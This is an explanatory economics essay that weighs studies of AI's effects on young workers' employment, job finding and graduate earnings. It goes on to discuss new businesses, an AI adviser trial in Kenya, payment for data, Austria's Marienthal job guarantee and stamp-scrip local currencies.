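Unemployment fell in November partly because people stopped looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

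One month is weak evidence, since a monthly change in this count has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), puts the average gain over three months at 47,000. He says that, by most estimates, this is enough to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration is close to zero.

Slow job growth can mean that employers don't want more workers or that they can't find them. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, quoted by Rainey, called the November figures "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one. But a shortage of workers should push up pay, and hourly wages rose by only 3 percent in a year when prices rose by 3.7 percent. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) also finds that, in most age and education groups, people out of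 work for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026). *1m+ missing jobs* also describes an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would imply. This is weaker evidence because it assumes that the old trend could have continued, which is doubtful when the labour force is shrinking. The researchers behind the estimate think AI may be partly responsible for the decline, along with higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic.

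### The 19 percent gap in payroll records

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings and divides them into five groups, or quintiles.

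The sample shows no economy-wide job loss. Employment grew by about 6 percent overall between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the quintile most exposed to AI.

For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing one result by the other gives

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

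so employment of young people in exposed occupations is about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. Older workers show no comparable gap. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Total employment of young workers in the sample fell by only about 2 percent, so the 19 percent is not the share who lost their jobs. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed quintiles and 43 were in the other three. The first group shrank by 11 percent, to 51, and the second grew by 10 percent, to 47, which makes a total of 98. That is still a poor result, because employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11 percent.

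Moves between the two groups also count twice, because they shrink one group and enlarge the other. Suppose that 3 of the 57 had taken less exposed jobs instead and nothing else had changed. The groups would then have 54 and 46 workers, and the same calculation would give a gap of about 11 percent, even though nobody was out of work. Such moves may still be bad for the workers who make them.

The gap comes mainly from hiring. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and among young people this decline has been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. But employers have hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. German factories adjusted to robots in much the same way.

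Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model, but not in the same way where users mostly work with it. In an analysis that includes both kinds of use and total use, a one-standard-deviation increase in the measure of handing tasks over is associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth at ages 22 to 25. The association weakens steadily with age. This is the paper's best evidence that AI is involved, since a general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern.

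A possible reason is that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. New graduates have plenty of this knowledge, but experienced workers also have tacit knowledge learned through practice, such as knowing when an unhappy client is about to leave. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, but the relationship is not statistically significant after controlling for education.

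Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base salary changes between more and less exposed occupations, but their data exclude bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs. Employers may also be slow to change salaries.

### Education, earlier trends and the payroll sample

Education is the biggest problem for the claim that AI reduced young workers' employment. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, their employment in the most exposed quintile fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. Also controlling for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, and it is no longer statistically significant.

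Graduates make up at most 35 percent of workers in each occupation in the least exposed quintile, so the main comparison is partly between young graduates and young people in manual work, cleaning and care. Anything that hurt graduates more, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, would widen the gap. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. They also find a gap among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers are graduates, which poor college teaching can't easily explain.

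Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, because people could do many of these jobs from home. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It had lost that gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and has fallen by about another 17 points since.

It is also uncertain how well the ADP sample represents the country, since it contains too many large firms and too many people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024:

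| Young workers in | Gap in ADP sample | Gap in government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The figures show employment growth in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed. The two sources give similar figures for offices but different ones for schools, hospitals and government. The government survey's total of −2 points is not statistically different from zero. Part of the difference between the sources may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers, but using the unweighted answers widens the total gap to only about 5 points. The 19 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all young Americans, although there is good evidence of a large gap in business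 services.

The researchers have become more cautious. Earlier versions of the paper emphasised an estimate that allowed for each firm's overall hiring, which gave a 13 percent decline in 2025. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that such estimates still indicate a decline but now depend more on technical choices. They describe their findings as patterns and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

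### Longer job searches

Unemployment can rise without more people losing their jobs. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

With s at 1 percent and f at 25 percent, unemployment is 3.8 percent. If f falls to 20 percent, unemployment rises to 4.8 percent with no additional layoffs.

According to *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially among the young. Workers in the exposed occupations aren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones.

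*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) at the Richmond Fed, also reports a larger fall in job finding among workers exposed to AI. Their companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), attributes roughly half of the national fall in job finding since mid-2023 to less exposed workers. AI can hardly be the direct reason why these workers take longer to find work, so at least part of the slowdown probably has a more general cause.

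A January 2026 Dallas Fed analysis instead attributes young workers' lower employment in exposed occupations mainly to fewer people moving into jobs directly from outside the labour force, rather than to layoffs or slow job finding among the unemployed. Students who aren't looking for work count as outside the labour force, so a student who has a job waiting at graduation may never be counted as unemployed. The two findings are compatible if employers are both recruiting fewer students and taking longer to hire experienced applicants.

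Researchers looking for AI-related layoffs have mostly found little evidence of them. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) use records from the state's employment department to count new unemployment insurance claims. Statewide, claims from occupations exposed to AI had not surged by May 2026. But they had risen among college-educated workers in those occupations and in the San Francisco Bay Area, and were high in technology industries. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, so either AI or the end of that hiring boom could explain where claims rose.

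Hyman and colleagues note that their statewide result agrees with work by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found no nationwide link between AI exposure and unemployment in the government's household survey. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports a similar result from Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, researchers at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, warns of a general rise in unemployment. They have not yet found a systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, but they did find tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25.

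### New graduates

Payroll data classify workers by their current occupation, so a computer science graduate working in a café counts as a café worker, in a less exposed occupation. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, avoids this weakness by giving each college major an exposure score based on the jobs its graduates used to take. The computer science graduate therefore counts as exposed wherever he or she works.

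According to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption*, the most exposed graduates' employment soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. The fall in earnings matters to the argument about new money because employment figures alone would not show it. But exposed majors also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, and a slump at software firms would hurt computer science graduates regardless of AI.

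The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* appears to contradict this. It finds that the share of graduates going into the most common occupations for their degree has changed little, even for the most exposed degrees. But a programmer who takes a job at a school instead of a software company changes industry and probably earns less, and this measure would not show it because the occupation is the same. The comparison may also leave out graduates without any job.

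*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the household survey behind the official unemployment rate to examine people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree and are no longer studying. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than during the rest of the year, so the paper compares June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. Fairlie and Wu expected 2026 to be the first year in which AI was common enough at work for an effect to show.

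They find no significant rise compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking. When they include this group, the unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher but still shows no significant increase in 2026.

Fairlie and Wu's comparison with earlier summers makes a gradual change hard to see. New York Fed data cited in the University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree* show that young graduates have had a higher unemployment rate than workers as a whole since 2022, which was unusual until recently. If AI had been making things slightly worse each year, the comparison years would already include part of its effect. The result is good evidence against the sudden collapse in 2026 that some business leaders had predicted, but weaker evidence against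 a slow deterioration.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compare 321 occupations by how much people use Claude for them. They report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment, almost the reverse of the payroll result. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to government records of pay and hours and found little change (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025).

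| Study | What it measures | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of employees aged 22–25 | More and less exposed occupations | 19% gap |
| Kaymak | Unemployment and time taken to find work | More and less exposed occupations | Slower job finding |
| Orr and colleagues | Graduates' first jobs and earnings | College majors by exposure | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |
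| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates' unemployment | Earlier summers, older graduates, young non-graduates | No significant rise |
| Hyman and colleagues | New claims for unemployment insurance | Exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT | No statewide surge |
| Edlich and Slok | Wages and employment at all ages | Occupations with high and low use of Claude | Slower wage growth, no job loss |

The four sources would each describe the computer science graduate in the café differently, and all would be accurate. In the payroll comparison, the graduate is one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation and one more in a less exposed one. Orr and colleagues would record a job with low pay, while Fairlie and Wu would count the graduate as employed. The graduate wouldn't appear in the California tracker, because someone who never had the programming job can't claim unemployment insurance for losing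 it.

Averages over all ages can also hide changes among young workers. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so an 11 percent fall in their employment would lower total employment by only about 1 percent. This could explain why Edlich and Slok see no job loss. Their wage result is harder to reconcile with the payroll data, and they find the largest effects among low-paid and service workers, not among the office workers for whom AI is usually thought most useful. Pay for low-wage workers had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown in wage growth may have little to do with AI.

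Small samples are another reason studies find "no effect". Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 8 percent are unemployed. The rate would have to change by about 2.4 points from one summer to the next before the usual significance test could distinguish the change from chance. The survey could therefore miss a net loss of two jobs per hundred young workers, the size of the loss in the ADP sample. It could also miss a larger loss in a small group. If the most exposed majors produced a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point.

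Results can also depend on how exposure is measured. In September 2026, the California tracker's three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations was 49,900 using a rating of what AI could do, and 65,300 using data on what people were using it for. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures and got similar results for young workers each time.

The studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Most are consistent with employers hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI while laying off few existing workers. They differ more on the size of the effect and whether AI caused it.

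### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and firms that stop expanding hire fewer beginners. To test whether this explained the 18-point gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used an estimate of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. Exposed occupations tend to react less than others, because the most sensitive jobs are in construction and similar work. The gap was unchanged when they adjusted for this difference, and it kept widening after rates had peaked.

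They acknowledge that their estimates of sensitivity come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so the test may underestimate how much the 2022 interest-rate increases hurt office work. But higher rates can't easily explain why older workers in the same occupations did better, unless a hiring freeze hurts young people most simply because they don't yet have jobs.

The end of the pandemic hiring boom can explain only the earlier part of the fall, because the gap reached its pre-pandemic level in late 2022 and then kept falling. If the boom's end were the full explanation, the gap should be largest in technology and should have closed by now. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. This also makes it unlikely that the main cause was a 2022 change in US tax law that stopped companies from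 deducting software development costs immediately.

The pre-pandemic level may be the wrong benchmark. Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says* describes a talk in which Kaymak explained that young graduates used to find work faster than young people with only a high school education, and that this advantage has been shrinking since about 2000. AI can't have started that trend, and if the trend continued after 2022, the advantage would have shrunk even without ChatGPT. However, a slow trend over 25 years doesn't explain a sharp fall in three years.

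Remote work is harder to rule out. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Most occupations that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they controlled for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the payroll data, their gap shrank only from 18 to 15 points. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available.

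On-site jobs can help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks are exposed to AI but mostly can't work from home. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in such occupations than in less exposed on-site work, and remote work can't directly explain the difference. But phone banking was eliminating tellers' jobs long before ChatGPT, so AI may not explain the slower growth either. The two causes may also reinforce each other, because firms that have moved their work online may find it easier to give some of it to AI.

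The tests make it unlikely that any one of these rival explanations accounts for the whole gap, but they don't rule out a combination. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), a Dallas Fed article, concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for work it can do more efficiently than people. That seems the most likely reading of the evidence for some entry-level office jobs, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the decline is due to AI.

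### What these records cannot identify

Exposure ratings don't show which employers use AI. Firms are anonymous in the ADP data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check whether the firms that bought AI were the ones that cut junior hiring. Instead, they grouped states by how much they use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. But states that use a lot of AI probably also have a lot of technology firms.

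Comparing employers who adopt AI with those who don't, as Humlum and Vestergaard did, can miss job losses. Successful firms may buy AI because they are growing, and that growth would hide any jobs the AI replaces. A firm might also stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work next year. The comparison would count that firm as a non-adopter, even though it cut jobs because of AI.

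None of these comparisons can measure AI's effect on total employment. They subtract the change in employment in less exposed occupations from the change in more exposed ones, so any effect common to both cancels out. AI can also affect the less exposed group indirectly, for example if displaced office workers spend less in restaurants or if cheaper software creates jobs in hospitals. Estimating the national effect would require a model of the whole economy, as it did for robots. Payroll samples that follow existing firms can also miss new jobs at start-ups.

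The evidence also lags behind the technology. The payroll data end in June 2026 and the graduate survey in August. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November, and employers will need time to reorganise around the newer systems. A quiet labour market in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how these systems will affect employment in 2028.

Some effects of weaker junior hiring would take even longer to appear. A firm that stops training junior accountants saves money at once and still has its senior ones. But unless AI can do the senior accountants' work by the time they retire, there will be too few experienced people to replace them, and the young people who were never hired will have missed years of training and pay.

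## New kinds of paid work and new businesses

People whom employers don't hire might still earn a living by creating value in other ways. They could start a business, do useful work that the government pays for, or charge for things they now give away, such as the data that train AI systems. The census index of job titles shows that new kinds of work have kept appearing since 1940, but it doesn't show whether someone who has just lost a job could earn a living from this work.

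### Many new businesses, few new employers

Americans filed a record 3.23 million business applications in the first half of 2026, according to Business Report's *America's startup boom is real, but it's not creating as many jobs*. But an application is only a request for a tax number. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) counts 534,947 applications in September and projects that 29,022 of these businesses, or about 5 percent, will start paying wages within four quarters. *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports almost the same proportion for October and points out that an owner can trade alone for a long time before hiring anyone.

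Many people who register a business don't live on it. Wink (2026), in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*, reports that solo filings have more than doubled since 2019, while full-time owners have stayed at about 6.1 percent of working Americans. Wink imagines a home health aide who earns $20 an hour at an agency and registers a business to take private clients on weekends. Her registration counts as a new business, but her main job hasn't changed. Fewer applicants now plan to pay wages than in 2019.

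The number of US businesses without employees grew by an average of 2.7 percent a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 1.1 percent for businesses with employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025). AI can't have started this trend, since even the fastest growth, in 2021 and 2022, came almost entirely before ChatGPT was released.

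The Census Bureau (2025) reports that the United States had 29.8 million businesses without employees in 2022, with total receipts of $1.7 trillion, or about $57,000 each. Receipts are revenue before expenses, so the owners earn less than this. A courier who takes in $57,000 and spends $25,000 on a van, fuel and insurance has $32,000 left. The 12.7 million businesses that women owned took in about $32,000 each before expenses. The count includes nearly anyone with receipts of $1,000 or more, so it mixes full-time consultants with people who occasionally sell cakes.

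### Start-ups in industries exposed to AI

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) compare American industries with high and low exposure to generative AI, using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. After ChatGPT came out, start-up formation rose about 20 percent more in the highly exposed industries. Some of the new firms sell products built on generative AI, and others use it to run a more ordinary business with fewer people. More of them are opening in places with little venture capital and few specialised workers.

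Start-ups in exposed industries each began with fewer employees, but there were enough of them that total employment in new firms rose by 7 percent. Average earnings in those firms rose by 5 percent. New firms also hired in the occupations most exposed to AI, where established employers have been cutting back.

The numbers don't fit together perfectly. Bena and colleagues also estimate that exposed start-ups had 25 percent fewer employees each. With 20 percent more firms, that would give

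1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90

or 10 percent fewer jobs, not 7 percent more. The likely explanation is that the estimates come from different data. The employment total covers all firms up to a year old, while much of the detail on individual start-ups comes from a database of innovative companies, which may need unusually few people.

Even if the 7 percent figure were reliable, it would not measure the effect on the whole industry. Suppose a design start-up with three employees wins customers from an agency, which then dismisses five people. Employment in new firms rises by three, but total employment falls by two.

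Bena and colleagues conclude that opportunity, rather than losing a job to AI, led most of these founders to start firms. The founders tended to come from occupations exposed to AI, but their previous employers had been growing, and they don't appear to have taken a pay cut to start a firm. The researchers could match only about a third of the start-ups to founders' online career profiles, which may overrepresent successful people. Still, an experienced programmer who leaves a good job to start a company is in a very different position from a graduate who never got a first job.

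Evidence from China is more encouraging for beginners. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined the registrations of 12.8 million new firms and found that formation rose after ChatGPT's release in areas that already had more AI expertise. All of the increase came from small firms and first-time entrepreneurs, and founders had less experience and fewer partners than before. The registrations show that AI helped these people open businesses, but they don't record how much the founders earned.

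### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

A randomised trial in Kenya tested whether AI could help existing business owners earn more. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of businesses such as fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet shops. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

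Half the owners received unlimited use of an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They sent it questions over WhatsApp, and it replied to each with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a conventional business guide. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guide, as only one participant mentioned it when describing changes to the business.

Over the next two months, the assistant made no detectable difference to average revenue and profits. But in the published version of the trial, the assistant made businesses that had started below the median do nearly 10 percent worse, while those that had started above it may have done over 15 percent better. The evidence for the gain is weaker than for the loss, falling just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07), according to the online appendix.

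Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. Weaker owners were especially likely to choose generic suggestions, such as lowering prices and advertising. Stronger owners picked changes that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or offering a new detergent at a car wash.

Lowering prices can reduce profit even if sales rise. Suppose a food stall sells 100 meals a day at 200 shillings each, and the ingredients cost 150 shillings per meal, leaving a daily profit of 5,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price by 10 percent, the profit on each meal falls from 50 shillings to 30, and the stall has to sell 167 meals a day to make the same profit.

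GPT-4 is now an old model, so the trial doesn't measure how good AI advice is today. A current model's reply might include a request for the stall's accounts and advice against the price cut. The trial's result about judgement will probably stay valid longer, because owners who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones benefit less from getting more suggestions.

### Lower costs and thinner margins

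Cutting prices works even less well when competitors do the same, and AI also makes it cheaper for competitors to start. In a hypothetical market for a small software product, the firms together have $1.2 million a year left after direct costs. Each firm has one founder and fixed costs, and people keep starting firms until doing so pays no more than a job.

| Situation | Fixed cost per firm | Pay in other jobs | Number of firms | Income per founder |
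|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $80,000 | $40,000 | 10 | $40,000 |
| AI lowers fixed costs | $20,000 | $40,000 | 20 | $40,000 |
| Pay in other jobs also falls | $20,000 | $20,000 | 30 | $20,000 |

If starting a firm becomes cheaper, twice as many people can run one, but none of them earns more than before. When pay in other jobs falls, founders' incomes fall too, because more people start firms in the same market. New businesses therefore can't be relied on to support incomes when wages fall across the economy.

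The example assumes that total spending is fixed and that any founder is as good as another. Competition on price would leave the firms with less than $1.2 million, while new products could bring in more. A founder with rare skills or loyal customers could also keep a larger share.

Product Hunt, a website where people launch new software and vote on it, shows some of this crowding. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, analysed over 160,000 launches. Annual launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023 and were nearly double the 2022 level by 2025. Launches by people working alone grew far faster than those by teams, especially in fields such as financial software where teams had been common.

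The site ranks new products every day, so about 3,650 places in the daily top ten are available each year. An average launch had roughly a one in eight chance of reaching the top ten in 2022 and one in eleven in 2023. Teams did better than average, and their share of the top ten rose from 50 to 53 percent after ChatGPT's release, although their share of all launches fell.

About 97 percent of solo products had no update on the site within a year of launch, but the figure was already 95 percent before ChatGPT. Many of these launches were probably experiments that nobody expected to last. Kim and colleagues warn that rapid imitation could reduce the returns to developing a product further. They had data on votes but not revenue, so lower profit margins are still a prediction.

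For now, people who already have scarce skills, good judgement or customers seem most likely to replace their wage with income from a new business. Many others still need their wage and use a business to add to it.

### Payment for data

Technology companies already make money from data that users supply without pay. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argue that companies should treat this data at least partly as work. In their view, treating data as free gives people little reason to supply good data, distributes the gains unequally and feeds fears of automation. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl make the same case in their book *Radical Markets* (2018), comparing data work to women's work that society took for granted.

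A company could pay for each contribution, such as a corrected translation, or pay a royalty when a system trained on it earns money. Royalties are harder to calculate, since one answer from an AI model may draw on millions of texts. A data union could negotiate a total payment and divide it among its members by a simpler rule.

Some data already have a price. The Remote Labor Index, for example, bought samples of freelancers' past work. The project needed particular files from skilled professionals, which are harder to replace than one person's holiday photos.

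There is no settled price for an ordinary person's data, but a rough estimate can start from what a company could afford:

payment per person = revenue × share paid for data / number of contributors

Suppose an AI company earned $100 billion a year using data from a billion people and paid them 20 percent of its revenue. Each would receive $20 a year. To pay everyone $10,000, the company would need $10 trillion. Even if ten such companies paid the same people, each person would get only $200.

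The payment could be much smaller still if companies paid only for what each person's data add. Suppose a data set is worth another $100 million each time the number of contributors grows tenfold. With 100 million contributors, it is worth $800 million, or $8 per person. But if one person withdrew, the company would lose only about 43 cents, so it would not pay that person $8.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues point out that a few dominant companies buy most data, which lets them keep the price low. They suggest that competition between buyers, regulation and a "data labor movement" could counter this power. Competition might raise the price towards the 43 cents. To get more than that, contributors would have to threaten together to stop supplying data.

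| Contributors who withdraw | Company's loss | Loss per person who withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.43 | $0.43 |
| 50 million | $30 million | $0.60 |
| 90 million | $100 million | $1.11 |
| 100 million | $800 million | $8.00 |

Collective bargaining is therefore a good reply to the objection in principle, but in this example a union gains little until almost everyone joins. That would be hard to organise across many countries, and the company could keep using data it already had. A law could require payment without a strike, but the payment would then work much like a tax on AI companies.

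Payment for data could plausibly replace a wage for specialists who produce rare material to order, such as a doctor who explains unusual scans, for as long as developers need it. Most people would get only a small supplement to their income. Payment for data would not help someone whose unpaid contribution is keeping an elderly neighbour company. Some communities reward this kind of help with their own currencies, and a government could pay for it with ordinary money.

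### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

An Austrian programme paid for this kind of work in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes the settlement of Marienthal. Marienthal became famous in 1933, when Marie Jahoda and colleagues published a study of what happened to its people after the only large factory closed. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident of the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

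Participants began with about eight weeks of training and counselling. The employment service then tried to place them with ordinary employers, paying all their labour costs for three months and two-thirds for the next nine. A new social enterprise offered work to anyone who didn't get such a job, and adapted the tasks and hours to each person's health and family duties. Its employees restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum.

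Participants could refuse the job and keep their unemployment benefits, but everyone who completed the training and received an offer accepted it. Of the 112 people eligible during the programme, 80 found work: 45 at the social enterprise, 22 with a subsidised private employer and 13 in an unsubsidised job. They earned at least the minimum that collective agreements set for their occupation, around €1,500 a month in 2020. The average wage in the municipality was €3,308.

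To measure the effects, Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had started, its average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. The €392 difference understates the gain from having a job, because some people in the early group were not yet working.

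The early group also reported greater well-being and scored higher on an index of the benefits Jahoda thought people get from work besides money, such as activity, social contact and recognition. Anxiety, depression and physical health did not change significantly. Only about 20 people in each group answered these questions, so the survey could have missed moderate effects. A year later, participants were still doing better than long-term unemployed people in similar towns, though only 30 percent of the people approached in those towns had responded.

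Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Most of the difference came from subsidised jobs. Unsubsidised employment rose only from 169 to 198 days, so the programme seldom led to an ordinary job.

Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the new jobs displaced other workers or that people stopped looking for work while they waited to qualify. Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, more than in any of the 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance, so the study may have missed some displacement.

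The programme was cheap relative to what Austria would have spent anyway. Benefits and employment services cost €1,092 a month for each eligible person in Gramatneusiedl, compared with €850 for similar people in other towns. The extra cost was higher in the period up to the end of 2022, averaging €388 a month, almost the same as the €390 increase in participants' incomes. Some of the money returned to the state through payroll taxes and social insurance contributions. The same jobs would cost more in a country with lower unemployment benefits, because it would save less on them.

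A guaranteed job can therefore replace a wage for people who would otherwise earn near the minimum, especially if ill health or family duties keep them out of ordinary jobs. An accountant on the average local wage would lose more than half of that income by moving to a guaranteed job. Unlike a private employer, a government can also keep paying people for work that a machine could do more cheaply, provided taxpayers accept the cost.

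It is much less clear whether the programme could grow to meet large job losses. The social enterprise employed 45 people in an area with a labour force of about 4,000. If automation put a tenth of that labour force out of work, the area would need about 400 jobs, and projects such as refurbishing a museum don't provide continuing work. Organisers would have to find a much larger amount of useful work, probably including care, without taking customers from the gardeners and carpenters who still had jobs.

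## How a new currency could help people without jobs, in theory

The Marienthal programme paid for useful local work in euros, whereas Lietaer wanted communities to pay for it with their own currencies. Whether local currencies would help depends on why people lack an income.

In a slump, a roofer may have no work even though plenty of roofs leak, because the owners are afraid to spend. When a translator's clients switch to AI, they still have money but no longer want what she sells. A man who looks after his elderly mother has more than enough to do, but nobody pays him for it.

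A new currency can help the roofer most, because he and his customers have something to offer each other and lack only the means or the confidence to pay. It helps the translator only if somebody gives her some or buys a different service from her. It could be used to pay the carer a wage, but a shop would still have to supply bread in exchange for it. For the translator and the carer, the main difficulty is finding someone to supply the goods they need.

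### Stamped money for a slump

Silvio Gesell, a German merchant in Buenos Aires, began writing about money after an economic crisis hit Argentina in the late 1880s. Rösl (2006) summarises his theory in *Regional currencies in Germany*. Goods rot and rust, so producers have to sell them, while people with money can wait. If too many people wait, goods pile up unsold. Gesell therefore proposed demurrage, a regular charge for holding money. People would have to buy stamps and stick them on their banknotes to keep the notes valid, at a cost of 0.1 percent of a note's value per week, or 5.2 percent a year.

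The American economist Irving Fisher promoted a local version during the Depression. Fisher (1933), in *Stamp Scrip*, describes how a town could issue $1,000 of it:

1. The town persuades a group of workmen and enough local merchants to accept the notes, known as scrip, at face value. It promises to exchange them for ordinary dollars after a year.
2. It hires the workmen to build a street and pays them in scrip, which they spend in the shops.
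3. Every Wednesday, whoever holds a one-dollar note has to add a 2-cent stamp, bought from the town, before passing it on.
4. After 52 weeks each note carries $1.04 worth of stamps. The town has collected $1,040, which pays for exchanging the notes and leaves $40 for running costs.

This charge is twenty times Gesell's, and anyone who kept a note all year would pay more for the stamps than the note was worth. People who spend their scrip before Wednesday pay nothing. Fisher's example is a grocer who takes in and pays out $60 of scrip in a week but holds about $10 of it on Wednesday. The stamps cost him 20 cents, or a third of 1 percent of those sales.

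Fisher writes that the street costs the town treasury nothing, but the residents have paid $1,040 for it. In a slump that can be a good bargain, because otherwise the workmen would have been idle and much of the trade would not have happened. Congress considered the idea on a national scale. A bill of February 1933, which Fisher reprints, would have had the Treasury issue up to $1 billion in stamped notes.

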